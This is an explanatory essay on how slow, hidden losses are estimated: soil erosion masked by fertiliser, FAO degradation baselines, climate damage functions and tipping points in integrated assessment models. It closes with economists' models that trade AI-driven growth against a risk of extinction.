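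Soil also has a slow natural inflow. Suppose a field loses 1 millimetre of soil a year, gains 0.1 millimetres, and has 200 millimetres more than its crops need. The spare soil lasts 200 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 222 years. Halving the loss to 0.5 millimetres extends that to 500 years, and cutting it to 0.1 makes the soil last indefinitely.

The rate of loss in this example is fairly realistic. Borrelli, Robinson and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Land use and climate change impacts on global soil erosion by water* that water moved 43 billion tonnes of soil in 2015, 41 percent of it from land under annual crops. That is about 8 tonnes per hectare of such land, or a layer roughly two thirds of a millimetre thick. But their model doesn't track where the soil settles, and some of it ends up further down the same slope.

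### Flat yields and a rising fertiliser bill

Suppose a wheat crop needs 200 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and takes half from the soil and half from fertiliser. As the soil thins, it supplies 1 kilogram less each year, and the farmer makes up the difference with more fertiliser. After 50 years the soil supplies half as much as it used to, but the yield hasn't changed. An analyst with only harvest data would put the damage at zero.

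The decline does show up in the farmer's costs. The price of replacing what is lost is called the *replacement cost*. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reports in *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* that over-fertilised crops often take up only 30 to 40 percent of the nutrients farmers apply. At 40 percent, replacing 50 kilograms of soil nitrogen takes 125 kilograms of fertiliser. If a kilogram costs $1, the replacement cost is $125 per hectare every year.

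Replacement cost can overstate the damage, because the crop may not have needed some of the lost nutrients. It can also understate the damage, because fertiliser replaces only part of what soil does. If soil holds 1.5 millimetres of water per centimetre of depth, a field that has lost 10 centimetres of soil holds 15 millimetres less water, which is three days' supply for a crop that uses 5 millimetres a day. This loss makes no difference in a wet summer but may ruin the harvest in a dry one. Heavy fertiliser use also pollutes rivers and acidifies soil, which can speed up the decline that the fertiliser hides.

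The same masking could happen with an AI safeguard. A company whose automated monitor is getting worse might keep its incident count steady by hiring more people to check the output. The payroll would then be a better indicator of the monitor's condition than the incident count would be.

### FAO's baseline of undegraded land

Comparing yields between places can be even more misleading than tracking them over time. When the FAO overlaid maps of land degradation and yields, it found that yields were closer to their potential where the land was more degraded. Intensive farming degrades soil, but it also brings the fertiliser, machinery and irrigation that keep yields high.

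To find the hidden loss, they estimated what the land would be like if people had never farmed it. The gap between that state and the present one is the land's *degradation debt*. They calculated it for three indicators:

- For organic carbon, a model reconstructs the soil as it would be without any land use, as in about 10,000 BCE. The researchers subtract today's carbon from that.
- For soil erosion, a model learns from protected areas which plants grow naturally in a given climate and terrain. It then predicts the natural plant cover of farmland, and the researchers calculate how much soil would wash away under it.
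- For soil water, they use changes in satellite measurements. These go back only a few decades, so this part of the baseline is much more recent than the other two.

The UN's development goals use 2000 to 2015 as their official baseline. FAO (2025) points out in a brief on the report that this baseline overlooks older degradation. A field that lost half its carbon by 1950 and has been stable since would count as undegraded.

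The researchers then divided the world's cropland into cells about 10 kilometres across and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how yields vary with degradation among otherwise similar places. They controlled for climate, terrain, fertiliser, irrigation, machinery, roads, property rights and other factors. Controlling for fertiliser removes much of the masking, because it compares degraded and less degraded land that receive similar amounts. But the result is causal only if the controls cover every other important difference between the places.

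FAO concluded that 1.7 billion people live where degradation has lowered yields by at least 10 percent. Its press release, *1.7 billion people experience lower crop yields due to land degradation* (2025), describes yields in these areas as "falling", which can easily be misread as a decline over time. The estimate compares yields at one date with what they would have been on healthier land, and actual yields may well have risen.

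FAO also estimates that reversing a tenth of the debt would restore 44 million tonnes of crops a year, enough to feed 154 million people. That tonnage is about ten times the loss its model gives for a 1 percent rise in degradation, so the researchers seem to have scaled up a small effect linearly. The figure shouldn't be multiplied by ten again to estimate the gain from reversing all of the debt.

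### When an owner lets the soil go

Depleting soil isn't necessarily a mistake. McConnell (1983), in *An Economic Model of Soil Conservation*, adds soil depth and soil loss to a simple farm model. He argues that under most institutional arrangements the owner would choose the same rate of erosion as society would, if the only harm from erosion is the loss of the soil itself.

Suppose a farmer can earn an extra $30 this year by ploughing in a way that erodes 1 millimetre of soil and lowers profits by $1 in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the lost future profits are worth $20 today, so the farmer ploughs that way. At 2 percent they are worth $50, so the farmer keeps the soil. An owner who plans to sell next year faces the same choice, because buyers will pay less for the damaged field.

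This reasoning applies only if the person making the decision also bears the future loss. In the example, a tenant with three years left on a lease would lose only $2.72 at a 5 percent discount rate, and would plough at almost any realistic rate. A landlord could forbid ploughing but would have to notice the loss of a millimetre of soil. Landlords may also invest less in conservation themselves. In the Southern Plains of the United States, an estimated 11 percent of owners who leased out all their land for cash invested in conservation between 1975 and 1977, compared with 31 percent of those who farmed part of their land and leased the rest for cash. Owners who farm may differ in other ways, so the lease may not explain the whole gap.

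The argument also fails if owners or buyers don't know what the soil is worth. Fertiliser makes this more likely because it can keep yields high on thin soil, which can then sell for nearly as much as deep soil. Erosion also harms other people when sediment fills reservoirs and pollutes rivers. McConnell recognises this harm and would have governments reduce erosion only where it causes significant pollution. This rule is too narrow where tenancy is common or where owners and buyers often don't know the soil's value.

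### From rainfall to yield

Global estimates of the damage from soil erosion link three models. The first is the Revised Universal Soil Loss Equation (RUSLE), which gives the tonnes of soil that water removes from a hectare each year:

A = R × K × L × S × C × P

R is the *erosivity* of the rain, or how strongly it can wear soil away. K is the *erodibility* of the soil, L the length of the slope and S its steepness (not the safeguard stock). C stands for plant cover and management, and P for conservation practices such as terraces. With R = 1,500, K = 0.03, L × S = 1.2, C = 0.25 and P = 1, in the usual metric units, the field loses 13.5 tonnes. A cover crop that halves C also halves the loss, to 6.75 tonnes.

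R describes the hazard, while C and P largely describe safeguards. If the rain gets heavier and farmers change nothing, the protection becomes obsolete, as a dike does when the sea rises.

The second link is a rule that turns soil erosion into lost yield. Sartori, Philippidis and colleagues (2019), in *A linkage between the biophysical and the economic*, assume that land loses 8 percent of its productivity if it loses more than 11 tonnes of soil per hectare a year, and nothing otherwise. For a whole country:

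productivity loss = 8% × share of farmland above 11 tonnes

The cover crop in the example would therefore eliminate the whole loss, while a field that loses 50 tonnes of soil would be no worse off than one that loses 12. About 24 percent of the world's arable land is above the limit, so an 8 percent loss on that land works out to an average of 1.9 percent across all arable land. The 8 percent comes from a review of field experiments, and the researchers call it highly uncertain.

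### Soil erosion to 2070

Borrelli and colleagues applied RUSLE to three scenarios that combine land use with greenhouse gas emissions. Sartori, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Remaining Loyal to Our Soil*, then converted the results into effects on harvests and income using the 8 percent rule and a CGE model, the type Countryman and McDonnell used for drug resistance.

| Emissions scenario | Soil erosion, land use alone | Soil erosion, land use and climate | Crop harvest in 2070 | World income in 2070 |
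|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −10% | +30% | −102 million tonnes | −$216 billion (0.06%) |
| Middle | +2% | +51% | −146 million tonnes | −$262 billion (0.09%) |
| High | +10% | +66% | −352 million tonnes | −$625 billion (0.12%) |

The changes in soil erosion are relative to 2015, and the crop and income losses are relative to a future without the added erosion.

Heavier rain causes most of the increase in soil erosion. Dividing the combined totals by the totals for land use alone shows that climate change adds 46 percent to erosion in the low scenario and 51 percent in the high one. Because these percentages are similar, the difference between the scenarios comes mainly from how much land people farm.

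In the high scenario, the central estimate is 72 billion tonnes a year, but the range is about 47 to 104 billion. The model leaves out wind and gully erosion, and Borrelli and colleagues could not check it against long-term field measurements because there are too few.

They also looked at conservation agriculture as a means of repair. It disturbs the soil less and keeps it covered, and is used on 11 to 14 percent of arable land. It would have to reach about 60 percent of crops to cancel the increase from land use alone in the high scenario, and they doubt it could also cancel the effect of heavier rain.

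The yield rule influences the economic results more than the soil forecast does. It caps losses at 8 percent, and some countries are already close to that. Indonesia's loss is 6.5 percent in the low scenario and 6.4 percent in the high one, although global erosion differs by more than a quarter between them. A loss of 6.5 percent implies that 81 percent of the country's farmland is above the erosion limit, so more erosion there changes little in the model.

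The rule's time span is also unclear. The 2019 study treats the loss as the effect of a single year, whereas the 2024 study uses the same 8 percent for the whole period from 2015 to 2070. If land lost 8 percent every year, it would have about 1 percent of its productivity left after 55 years. The rule makes more sense as a lasting gap between severely eroded land and other land. But then much of the gap was already present in the 2014 economic data that the 2024 study starts from, and the study seems to count it again.

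### From yield to world income

For the 2019 study, the researchers ran the CGE model in reverse. The economic data for 2011 already reflected eroded soil, so they restored the land's lost productivity in the model and measured the difference. Soil erosion cost the world economy $8 billion a year, or about 0.01 percent of its income. According to the conference version, by Montanarella, Ferrari and colleagues, erosion lowered production of crops and other food by 33.7 million tonnes and raised world prices by 0.4 to 3.5 percent, with rice affected most.

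Trade offsets part of the physical loss. Badly affected regions, such as India, Brazil and South-East Asia, harvested about 31 million tonnes less in total, while regions with milder soil erosion harvested about 9 million tonnes more. Farmers also used an extra 223,000 square kilometres of land and 48 billion cubic metres of water.

These adjustments help explain why estimates from different methods differ so much. Sartori and colleagues cite a study of the European Union in which the direct cost of lost crop productivity was €1.25 billion, but income fell by only €155 million once the economy had adjusted. For Africa, Montanarella and colleagues compare an earlier estimate of 280 million tonnes of lost crops a year with their own result, a gain of 0.35 million tonnes. Trade and new farmland account for only part of that gap, because the two estimates also rest on different assumptions about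 how erosion affects yields.

The $625 billion figure appears to be the loss in 2070 alone, because it equals 0.12 percent of one year's projected income. Sartori and colleagues, however, divide it by 56 years to get an average loss of $11 billion a year. If the annual loss grew steadily from zero in 2014, it would average about $310 billion and total $17.5 trillion before discounting.

### Whether the small loss is real

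In the 2070 estimates, the percentage loss of crops is about fourteen times the percentage loss of income. This is partly because farming produces only a few percent of world income, and land earns only part of that, perhaps 1 percent of the total. If land becomes 1.9 percent less productive, income initially falls by 1.9 percent of 1 percent, or about $14 billion in 2011. The model's estimate of $8 billion is of the same order, so the small loss of income is a genuine finding when the loss of productivity is small.

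It is a finding about income, though, and leaves out much of the harm. When farmers clear new land to replace worn-out fields, the crops count as output but the lost forest doesn't count as a cost. Montanarella and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate omits flooding, sediment and lost biodiversity. They cite estimates of $40 billion to $490 billion a year for the cost of land degradation as a whole. Income also gives little weight to poor people, for whom a 2 percent rise in food prices can mean fewer meals. (Income has similar problems as a measure of losses from AI.)

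For large losses, the small estimated effect on income is mostly an artefact of the method. The yield rule excludes such losses, and the arithmetic based on land's share of income stops working because food becomes more valuable as it gets scarce. If a 1 percent smaller harvest raises food prices by about 5 percent, and demand keeps responding in the same way, a 20 percent smaller harvest would triple the price. If each missing tonne is valued at the price somebody would have paid for it, the 20 percent shortfall costs about 35 times as much as the 1 percent shortfall, rather than 20 times.

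Substitutes can also run out. Crop losses are largest in the high-emissions scenario, but soil erosion leads farmers to add only 10 million hectares of farmland there, compared with 27 million in the low-emissions scenario. Farmers in the high-emissions scenario have already taken most of the suitable land, so clearing more is expensive.

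## Climate damages: turning a slow change into lost income

The soil estimates can't show a loss above 8 percent, because the yield rule stops there. Climate economists have tried to estimate the damage from temperatures that no modern economy has lived through. Warming builds up slowly, like soil loss, and most of the damage in their models is a flow loss. Their estimates for similar amounts of warming range from a few percent of world income to more than half of it. Much of that difference comes from the shape of the damage function and from how long economists assume a loss lasts.

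### From emissions to damage

An *integrated assessment model* links a model of the economy to a model of a physical system, such as the climate, and puts a monetary value on the damage. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) divides such models into three blocks: an economy that emits carbon dioxide (CO2), a climate that warms, and a damage function that converts the warming into a cost to the economy.

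The most widely used model is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the economist William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, DICE-2023. It repeats these steps for every five years of model time:

1. The world produces output from capital, labour and a level of technology that improves at a preset pace.
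2. Production causes emissions. The model multiplies output by a carbon intensity, which at first falls by 1.5 percent a year, and adds emissions from land use. It then takes off the share that policy prevents, about 5 percent under current policies.
3. The emissions add to the stock of CO2 in the air, while oceans and land absorb part of it.
4. The extra CO2 traps heat. Each doubling of the concentration eventually warms the world by 3 °C, with a delay while the oceans heat up.
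5. The damage function turns the temperature into a percentage of output. The world loses that percentage and divides the rest between consumption and investment.

To price emissions, economists run the model again with a little more CO2 and add up the extra damage, discounted to the present. The result per tonne is the *social cost of carbon*.

The oceans and plants in step 3 are a natural safeguard that weakens with use, much as antibiotics do. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of carbon-cycle models in which 30 percent of a 100-billion-tonne release of carbon is still in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a 5,000-billion-tonne release. Earlier versions of DICE left out this weakening. The 2023 version has a variable that raises the share left in the air as the sinks fill up and the world warms, although it still matches the full models poorly for very large releases.

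This erosion is hard to see in the temperature. Warming depends on doublings of CO2, so each tonne added to the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, which roughly cancels the effect of the weakening sinks. Some models therefore skip steps 3 and 4. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, for example, makes warming proportional to total emissions, at 0.42 to 0.82 °C per trillion tonnes of CO2. This shortcut has no variable for the condition of the sinks, so modellers can't use it to test what would happen if the sinks failed faster than expected.

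### Curves that agree until they matter

In DICE-2023, the share of output lost at a warming of T degrees above pre-industrial temperatures is

D = 0.003467 × T²

The coefficient comes from an estimate of the loss at 3 °C. In the working-paper version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) start with 1.62 percent from a survey of published studies, then add 1 percent for tipping points and a judgement-based 0.5 percent for everything else the studies leave out. The two additions make up almost half of the total, 3.12 percent. Dividing that total by 3² gives the coefficient, which is nearly twice the one in the 2016 version.

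With a quadratic function, doubling the warming quadruples the loss, so the loss at 6 °C is 12.5 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using the function at such temperatures because they calibrated it for 1 to 4 °C.

A *logistic* function is S-shaped. It rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off as the loss approaches 100 percent:

D = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(T − m)))

Here m is the warming at which half of output is lost, and k sets the steepness. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *How large would you like your climate risk to be?* argues for a curve of this kind on the grounds that economic activity must cease at some temperature, possibly as low as 5 °C. According to Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, the economist Martin Weitzman suggested a middle course in 2012, adding a term with a high exponent to the quadratic so that half of output is lost at 6 °C.

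The table compares the three shapes. The logistic curve matches DICE at 1 and 2 °C with k = 1.40 and m = 5.05. The middle column adds a T⁷ term, sized to give Weitzman's 50 percent.

| Warming | DICE-2023 | With a steep extra term | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 9.6% | 19% |
| 5 °C | 8.7% | 25% | 48% |
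| 6 °C | 12.5% | 50% | 79% |

Up to 2 °C of warming, the three curves differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the effect of ordinary recessions and booms. We therefore cannot tell from economic data collected below 2 °C which curve is right. At 4 °C, the logistic loss is more than three times the quadratic one. A modeller has to justify the choice of curve for high warming with an argument about how economies fail, because all three fit past data equally well.

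### Losing income or losing growth

DICE subtracts climate damage from each year's output. If the world cooled again, nearly all of the lost income would return, except for a little lost because people invested less while they were poorer. Economists call this a *level effect*. Warming may also have a *growth effect*, in which it slows productivity growth or wears out capital faster, so that the economy starts each year from a lower point.

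A one-off loss of 1 percent leaves income 1 percent lower after 80 years. Taking 0.05 percentage points off growth every year does less damage for the first 20 years, but after 80 years income is 0.9995^80, or 96.1 percent, of what it would have been, and the 3.9 percent loss is still growing.

To tell whether warming lowers the level of income or its growth rate, economists look at what happens after unusual weather. Suppose a hot year cuts a country's income by 1 percent. If growth the next year is a percentage point faster than normal, the country has recovered and the effect was on the level. If growth only returns to normal, the loss is permanent. Now suppose that warming makes every year as hot as that one. If the country recovers fully from each year's loss, it is always 1 percent poorer than it would have been, but if it never recovers, it loses another 1 percent every year and is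 55 percent poorer after 80 years.

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, allow for anything in between. In their model, each year's damage applies to

φ × (income without warming) + (1 − φ) × (actual income last year)

The weight φ is the share of last year's gap that the economy makes up. With new damage of 1 percent a year, the loss settles at 1 percent if φ is 1, at 2 percent if φ is 0.5, and at about 9 percent if φ is 0.1. The loss grows without limit only if φ is exactly 0. This explains why Dietz and colleagues find that their results are fairly robust across most values of φ, while pure growth damages, where φ is 0, push the social cost of carbon into the thousands of dollars per tonne. φ is in effect a rate of repair, and even slow repair limits the loss. A model of AI safeguards needs a similar number for how much lost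 protection people restore each year.

The main estimates vary widely. Among those where warming lowers the level of income, the survey behind DICE puts the loss at 1.6 percent at 3 °C. Among those where warming slows growth, the Thinking Ahead Institute reports a loss of 23 percent at 4 °C from Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) and 7 percent at 4.5 °C from Kahn and colleagues (2019). Kahn's group measures heat against a norm that moves with the climate, so people in their model partly adapt to it. This explains some of the threefold gap, so knowing that an estimate includes a growth effect tells you little about its size.

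Recent evidence points to something between the extremes. In *The Representation of Climate Impacts in the FRIDAv2.1 Integrated Assessment Model*, Wells, Blanz and colleagues describe the debate as unsettled but cite a 2022 study by Bastien-Olvera and colleagues that detected growth effects. In *Reply to Keen et al*, also in 2022, Dietz's group wrote that the latest evidence does not support pure growth damages. Both can be true if economies recover only partially.

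Small reductions in annual growth can add up to a large loss of income. In November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner showed in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* that studies usually apply the yearly average warming to every day of the year, although some seasons warm more than others. Correcting this takes a further 0.052 percentage points off projected annual growth by mid-century. A reduction of that size lasting 80 years with no recovery would cost about 4 percent of income, more than DICE's total for 3 °C of warming.

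The persistence of damages also changes the recommended policy. In the 2016 version of DICE, costs and benefits balanced best at about 4 °C of warming by 2100. When *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020) added Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's estimates of damages to economic growth to DICE, the optimum fell to about 2 °C or below.

### One country's data

The most influential estimate of partial persistence was *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* in April 2024. They used four decades of growth data from about 1,600 regions to estimate how long the effects of weather last, rather than assuming that the effects vanish at once or last for ever. Their median estimate was that warming would lower world income by 19 percent by mid-century.

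In November 2024, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, built this result into the scenarios that many banks use. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* puts the new losses at 15 percent of world output by 2050 and 30 percent by 2100, three times the earlier figures. The climate forecast had hardly changed, and NGFS (2024) attributed most of the increase to the persistence of climate shocks.

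The first correction by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, *Author Correction* (2024), dealt only with misprinted values in some tables. In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques that identified serious problems, one by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang and the other by Christof Schötz. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang found that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the country's figures for 1995 to 1999 used the wrong exchange rate, so income appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000. Woodward and Ballard (2025), in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*, report that the projected loss for 2100 was 62 percent with Uzbekistan and 23 percent without it. Both critiques also pointed out that neighbouring regions have similar weather and economic fortunes. The 1,600 regions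 therefore contained less independent information than the study assumed, and its uncertainty range was too narrow.

Kotz and his co-authors told Retraction Watch (2025) that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". They corrected the data, added controls and recalculated the uncertainty. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and they retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2025), in *Retraction Note*, give the effect on the results:

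| Result for mid-century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss of income | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Probability that high and low emissions already lead to different damage by 2050 | 99% | 90% |

The medians are from the Potsdam Institute. The researchers posted the revised manuscript in August 2025, and it has replaced the retracted paper for now. It had not been peer reviewed at the time of the retraction, and the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) said the researchers would resubmit it. NGFS (2025) warned users about its existing scenarios and promised a new method for the next set, due at the end of 2026.

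The small change in the median is somewhat reassuring, although the same researchers chose the new controls after they knew about the problem. The drop from 62 to 23 percent is more instructive. In a model where losses persist, a mistake about growth compounds every year, so five years of bad data from one country could distort a global estimate a century later. A similar mistake in a pure level model would stay the same size.

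### Adding tipping points

A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a different state, as when an ice sheet starts to break up. Until recently, most economic models ignored tipping points or represented them with an arbitrary drop in income. Dietz and colleagues found 52 papers that model at least one, selected those with a basis in physics, and rebuilt eight tipping points in a single integrated assessment model.

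Some of these are gradual processes, such as thawing permafrost, which releases more CO2 and methane as it gets warmer. Others are events with a hazard rate that rises with temperature. Cai gives a typical formula for the chance of such an event in one period:

p = 1 − e^(−λ × (T − threshold))

Below the threshold, the chance of the event is zero. If λ is 0.002 per degree per year and the threshold is 1 °C, a world at 3 °C has a hazard rate of 0.004 a year. Over 80 years the cumulative hazard is 0.32, and the probability of the event is 27 percent. The damage may still arrive slowly. For example, the sea rises gradually once the West Antarctic ice sheet begins to disintegrate.

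In the model's main version, the eight tipping points together raise the social cost of carbon by 24.5 percent, from $52 to $65 a tonne. More than half of the increase (13.1 points) comes from methane escaping from frozen deposits under the sea, and 8.4 points come from permafrost. The two great ice sheets together add 4.7 points, changes in the Indian monsoon add 1.3, and dieback of the Amazon rainforest adds only 0.1. A weaker Atlantic Ocean circulation lowers the cost by 1.4 points because it cools some countries, mainly in Europe. Melting sea ice and snow lower it by another 1.7 points. When Dietz and colleagues vary all the uncertain inputs at once, the average increase is 42.8 percent, and the cost at least doubles in about a tenth of the runs.

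They also summarise the extra damage as a curve, with a loss of about 1 percent of consumption at 3 °C and 1.4 percent at 6 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus used the 1 percent figure in DICE but made the curve quadratic, like the rest of their damage function. This gives a loss of 4 percent at 6 °C, nearly three times the original estimate. DICE therefore represents tipping points only as a slightly steeper smooth curve, and its damages never jump.

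Keen and colleagues (2022) objected that the estimates cannot be reconciled with the scientific literature and singled out the curve of extra damage. Dietz and colleagues replied that the curve leaves out all the ordinary damage from warming, which is much larger, and that they had already said their numbers were probably too low. They're right about the curve, but the concession is important because their modules omit some losses. The Amazon module counts only the carbon that the dying forest releases, so it assigns no cost to the loss of the forest itself. The Atlantic module works only through temperature and ignores changes in rainfall and fisheries. The largest item, methane from undersea deposits, is also uncertain. It adds anything from 4 to 49 percent to the social cost of carbon, depending on how much methane escapes.

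Other models give far larger effects. Cai describes one he built with Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek in 2016, in which five interacting tipping points raise the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold, probably partly because society in that model will pay heavily to avoid risk. In a related model with a single tipping point, most of the damage comes after the tipping event. The social cost of carbon still falls sharply as soon as the event happens, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent that damage, so a safeguard's value can be highest just before it fails.

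### When the worst case dominates

Weitzman argued in 2009 that a small chance of an extreme outcome could matter more to the estimate than everything else. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance of 3 °C of warming and a 5 percent chance of 6 °C. With DICE's damage function, the expected loss is 3.6 percent, and the hotter case accounts for 17 percent of that. With the steep extra term, the expected loss is 6.0 percent, and the hotter case accounts for 42 percent.

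Counting wellbeing instead of income gives the extreme case more weight, since a lost dollar hurts more the poorer people are. At its standard setting, DICE's formula for wellbeing gives consumption c a value of −2/√c. If normal consumption is 1, losing 99 percent of it lowers wellbeing by 18 units, losing 99.99 percent by 198, and losing 99.9999 percent by 1,998. Each further hundredfold cut in consumption multiplies the harm by about ten. If each outcome in this series is more than a tenth as likely as the one before, every step adds more to the expected harm than the last, and the total is infinite. Probabilities that decline this slowly form a *fat tail*. Weitzman argued that people who know little about the climate's response to large emissions should expect fat tails, because a few decades of data can't rule out the worst cases.

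Nordhaus and other critics replied that the infinite result depends on how the formula behaves when consumption is close to zero, where nobody has any evidence. It would also require society to spend almost everything it has on preventing any catastrophe with a fat tail, and several catastrophes might have one. Capping the loss in the worst outcome removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the cap, so the modeller has to put a value on the end of civilisation.

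The milder version of the argument still holds despite these objections. When Dietz and colleagues assume a more risk-averse society, tipping points raise the average social cost of carbon by 58 percent but the median by only 22 percent, because a small number of very bad runs pull up the average. Little research supports the economic side of those runs. *The risk of climate ruin* notes that research on tipping points has concentrated on the physical changes, with very little work on how crossing one would affect a society.

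### Crossing societies with climates

Future climate damage depends on how much the world warms and on what society is like at the time. Climate researchers therefore use two sets of scenarios. The five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which have names such as "Sustainability" and "Regional Rivalry", describe population, income and technology. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) describe greenhouse gas levels in the air, and so the amount of warming. Researchers can combine a society from one set with a climate from the other.

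An example with DICE's damage function and two invented societies shows why this is useful:

| Yearly loss in 2100 | 2 °C | 4 °C |
|---|---|---|
| World income of $250 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $13.9 trillion |
| World income of $500 trillion | $6.9 trillion | $27.7 trillion |

A researcher with only two scenarios, a poorer cool world and a richer hot one, would see the loss rise from $3.5 trillion to $27.7 trillion and might blame warming for all of it. The other two cells show that warming multiplies the loss by four and income multiplies it by two. In reality, the percentages would differ between societies as well, because richer people can afford sea walls and air conditioning, and the crossed design can show that too. (A later section applies the same design to AI.)

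A society that has given up fossil fuels will not produce the highest concentrations, so Dietz and colleagues pair those only with the pathway called "Fossil-fueled Development". A deeper problem is that the SSPs leave out climate damage. Wells and colleagues explain that this is deliberate, so that researchers who add damage later don't count it twice. A society in these scenarios can therefore grow rich on fossil fuels for a century while the warming it causes affects neither its growth nor its emissions. This simplification is tolerable when damages are level effects of a few percent, but not when they are large growth effects, because the society would never reach the income the scenario assumes.

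*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), the newest design, sets out high, medium and low paths for the next round of climate modelling, with the medium ones tied to current policies. It extends the paths to 2500 to find out which changes are reversible. Wells and colleagues expect climate and damage to remain separate.

### Which uncertainties move the results

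Discounting has the largest effect in most comparisons. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) starts with the 2016 version of DICE, at $44 a tonne, and replaces its parts one at a time. New climate and population models and a new discounting method with a near-term rate of 3 percent raise the cost to $59. New damage functions raise it to $80. Lowering the near-term discount rate from 3 to 2 percent then raises it to $185. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, also find that discounting matters most for the carbon price in the near term, while the pace of technological progress matters most later.

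Such rankings depend on which alternatives the researchers try, and an uncertainty looks small if all of them make roughly the same assumption about it. When the 2022 study replaced its damage functions with two others from the literature, the social cost of carbon changed by only −18 to +11 percent. Neither alternative resembled the pure growth damages that raised the cost almost a hundredfold for Dietz and colleagues.

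Two recent reviews focus more on the models' remaining weaknesses. Cai stresses that DICE treats the future as certain, and that including economic and climate risks in the model can substantially change the social cost of carbon. Chang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling*, list the main unsolved problems as the treatment of uncertainty, the pricing of damage, long-term economic effects, and extreme weather and adaptation.

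Many critics believe the standard damage functions are too low. Barrage and Nordhaus themselves say the studies they draw on generally omit lost biodiversity, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. According to the Thinking Ahead Institute, some models assume that 85 to 90 percent of the economy is safe because it is indoors. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises a report based on the views of 68 climate scientists, who largely agreed that current functions understate the danger. They said that a global average temperature hides the extremes that do the harm, and that damage spreads through supply chains and credit markets. The report recommends using a loss of 44 to 88 percent at 3 °C, at least fourteen times DICE's figure.

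Defenders of the current functions can say that each part of DICE's 3.12 percent has a stated source, so others can challenge it, and that Barrage and Nordhaus nearly doubled the coefficient when new evidence appeared. The model's temperatures also stay within the calibrated range for the first hundred years. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that better data, climate science and computing have answered much of the economist Robert Pindyck's 2013 criticism that integrated assessment models were close to useless for policy. After the retraction, the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* argued that a dispute about the right figure does not remove the threat.

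The critics are probably right that the damage estimates are too low, because they omit many harms. Some omissions raise the estimated losses, though. The NGFS scenarios, for example, leave out long-term adaptation. The range of 44 to 88 percent is also hard to accept as an estimate of income. Climate scientists know more than economists about what 3 °C would do to harvests and coastlines, but they have no special knowledge of how fast people would move, rebuild or change jobs, which heavily affects the size of the loss. For warming up to about 3 °C, DICE's curve is a reasonable lower estimate. Above 4 °C, it is an extrapolation that Barrage and Nordhaus advise against, and the steeper curves are guesses too.

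## How economists model AI risk as a sudden catastrophe

Economists who model AI risk mostly assume a single catastrophe, usually human extinction, that either happens or doesn't. They therefore avoid the kind of disagreement climate economists have about how damage grows with temperature. Their results depend on the probability of the catastrophe and the value of what it would destroy.

### Growth against a chance of extinction

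*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; published in a journal in 2024) considers how long a society should run a dangerous AI that makes it richer. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a hazard rate h of the AI killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person is c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−hT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption per person stays at c for ever.

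If u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming c, the society should choose T to maximise e^(−hT) × u(c). One more year of use puts everything at risk with probability h, which costs h × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to wellbeing, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The society should continue as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and stop when

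u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ h

The left side of the equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. If AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable hazard rate is therefore 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent a year. At a hazard rate of 2 percent, the society should never switch the AI on, but at 1 percent, the right side is 10, and the society should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

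### Curvature and longer lives

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this curvature with a number, γ. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. The table gives Jones's results for a hazard rate of 1 percent a year.

| γ | Growth in consumption | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
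|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
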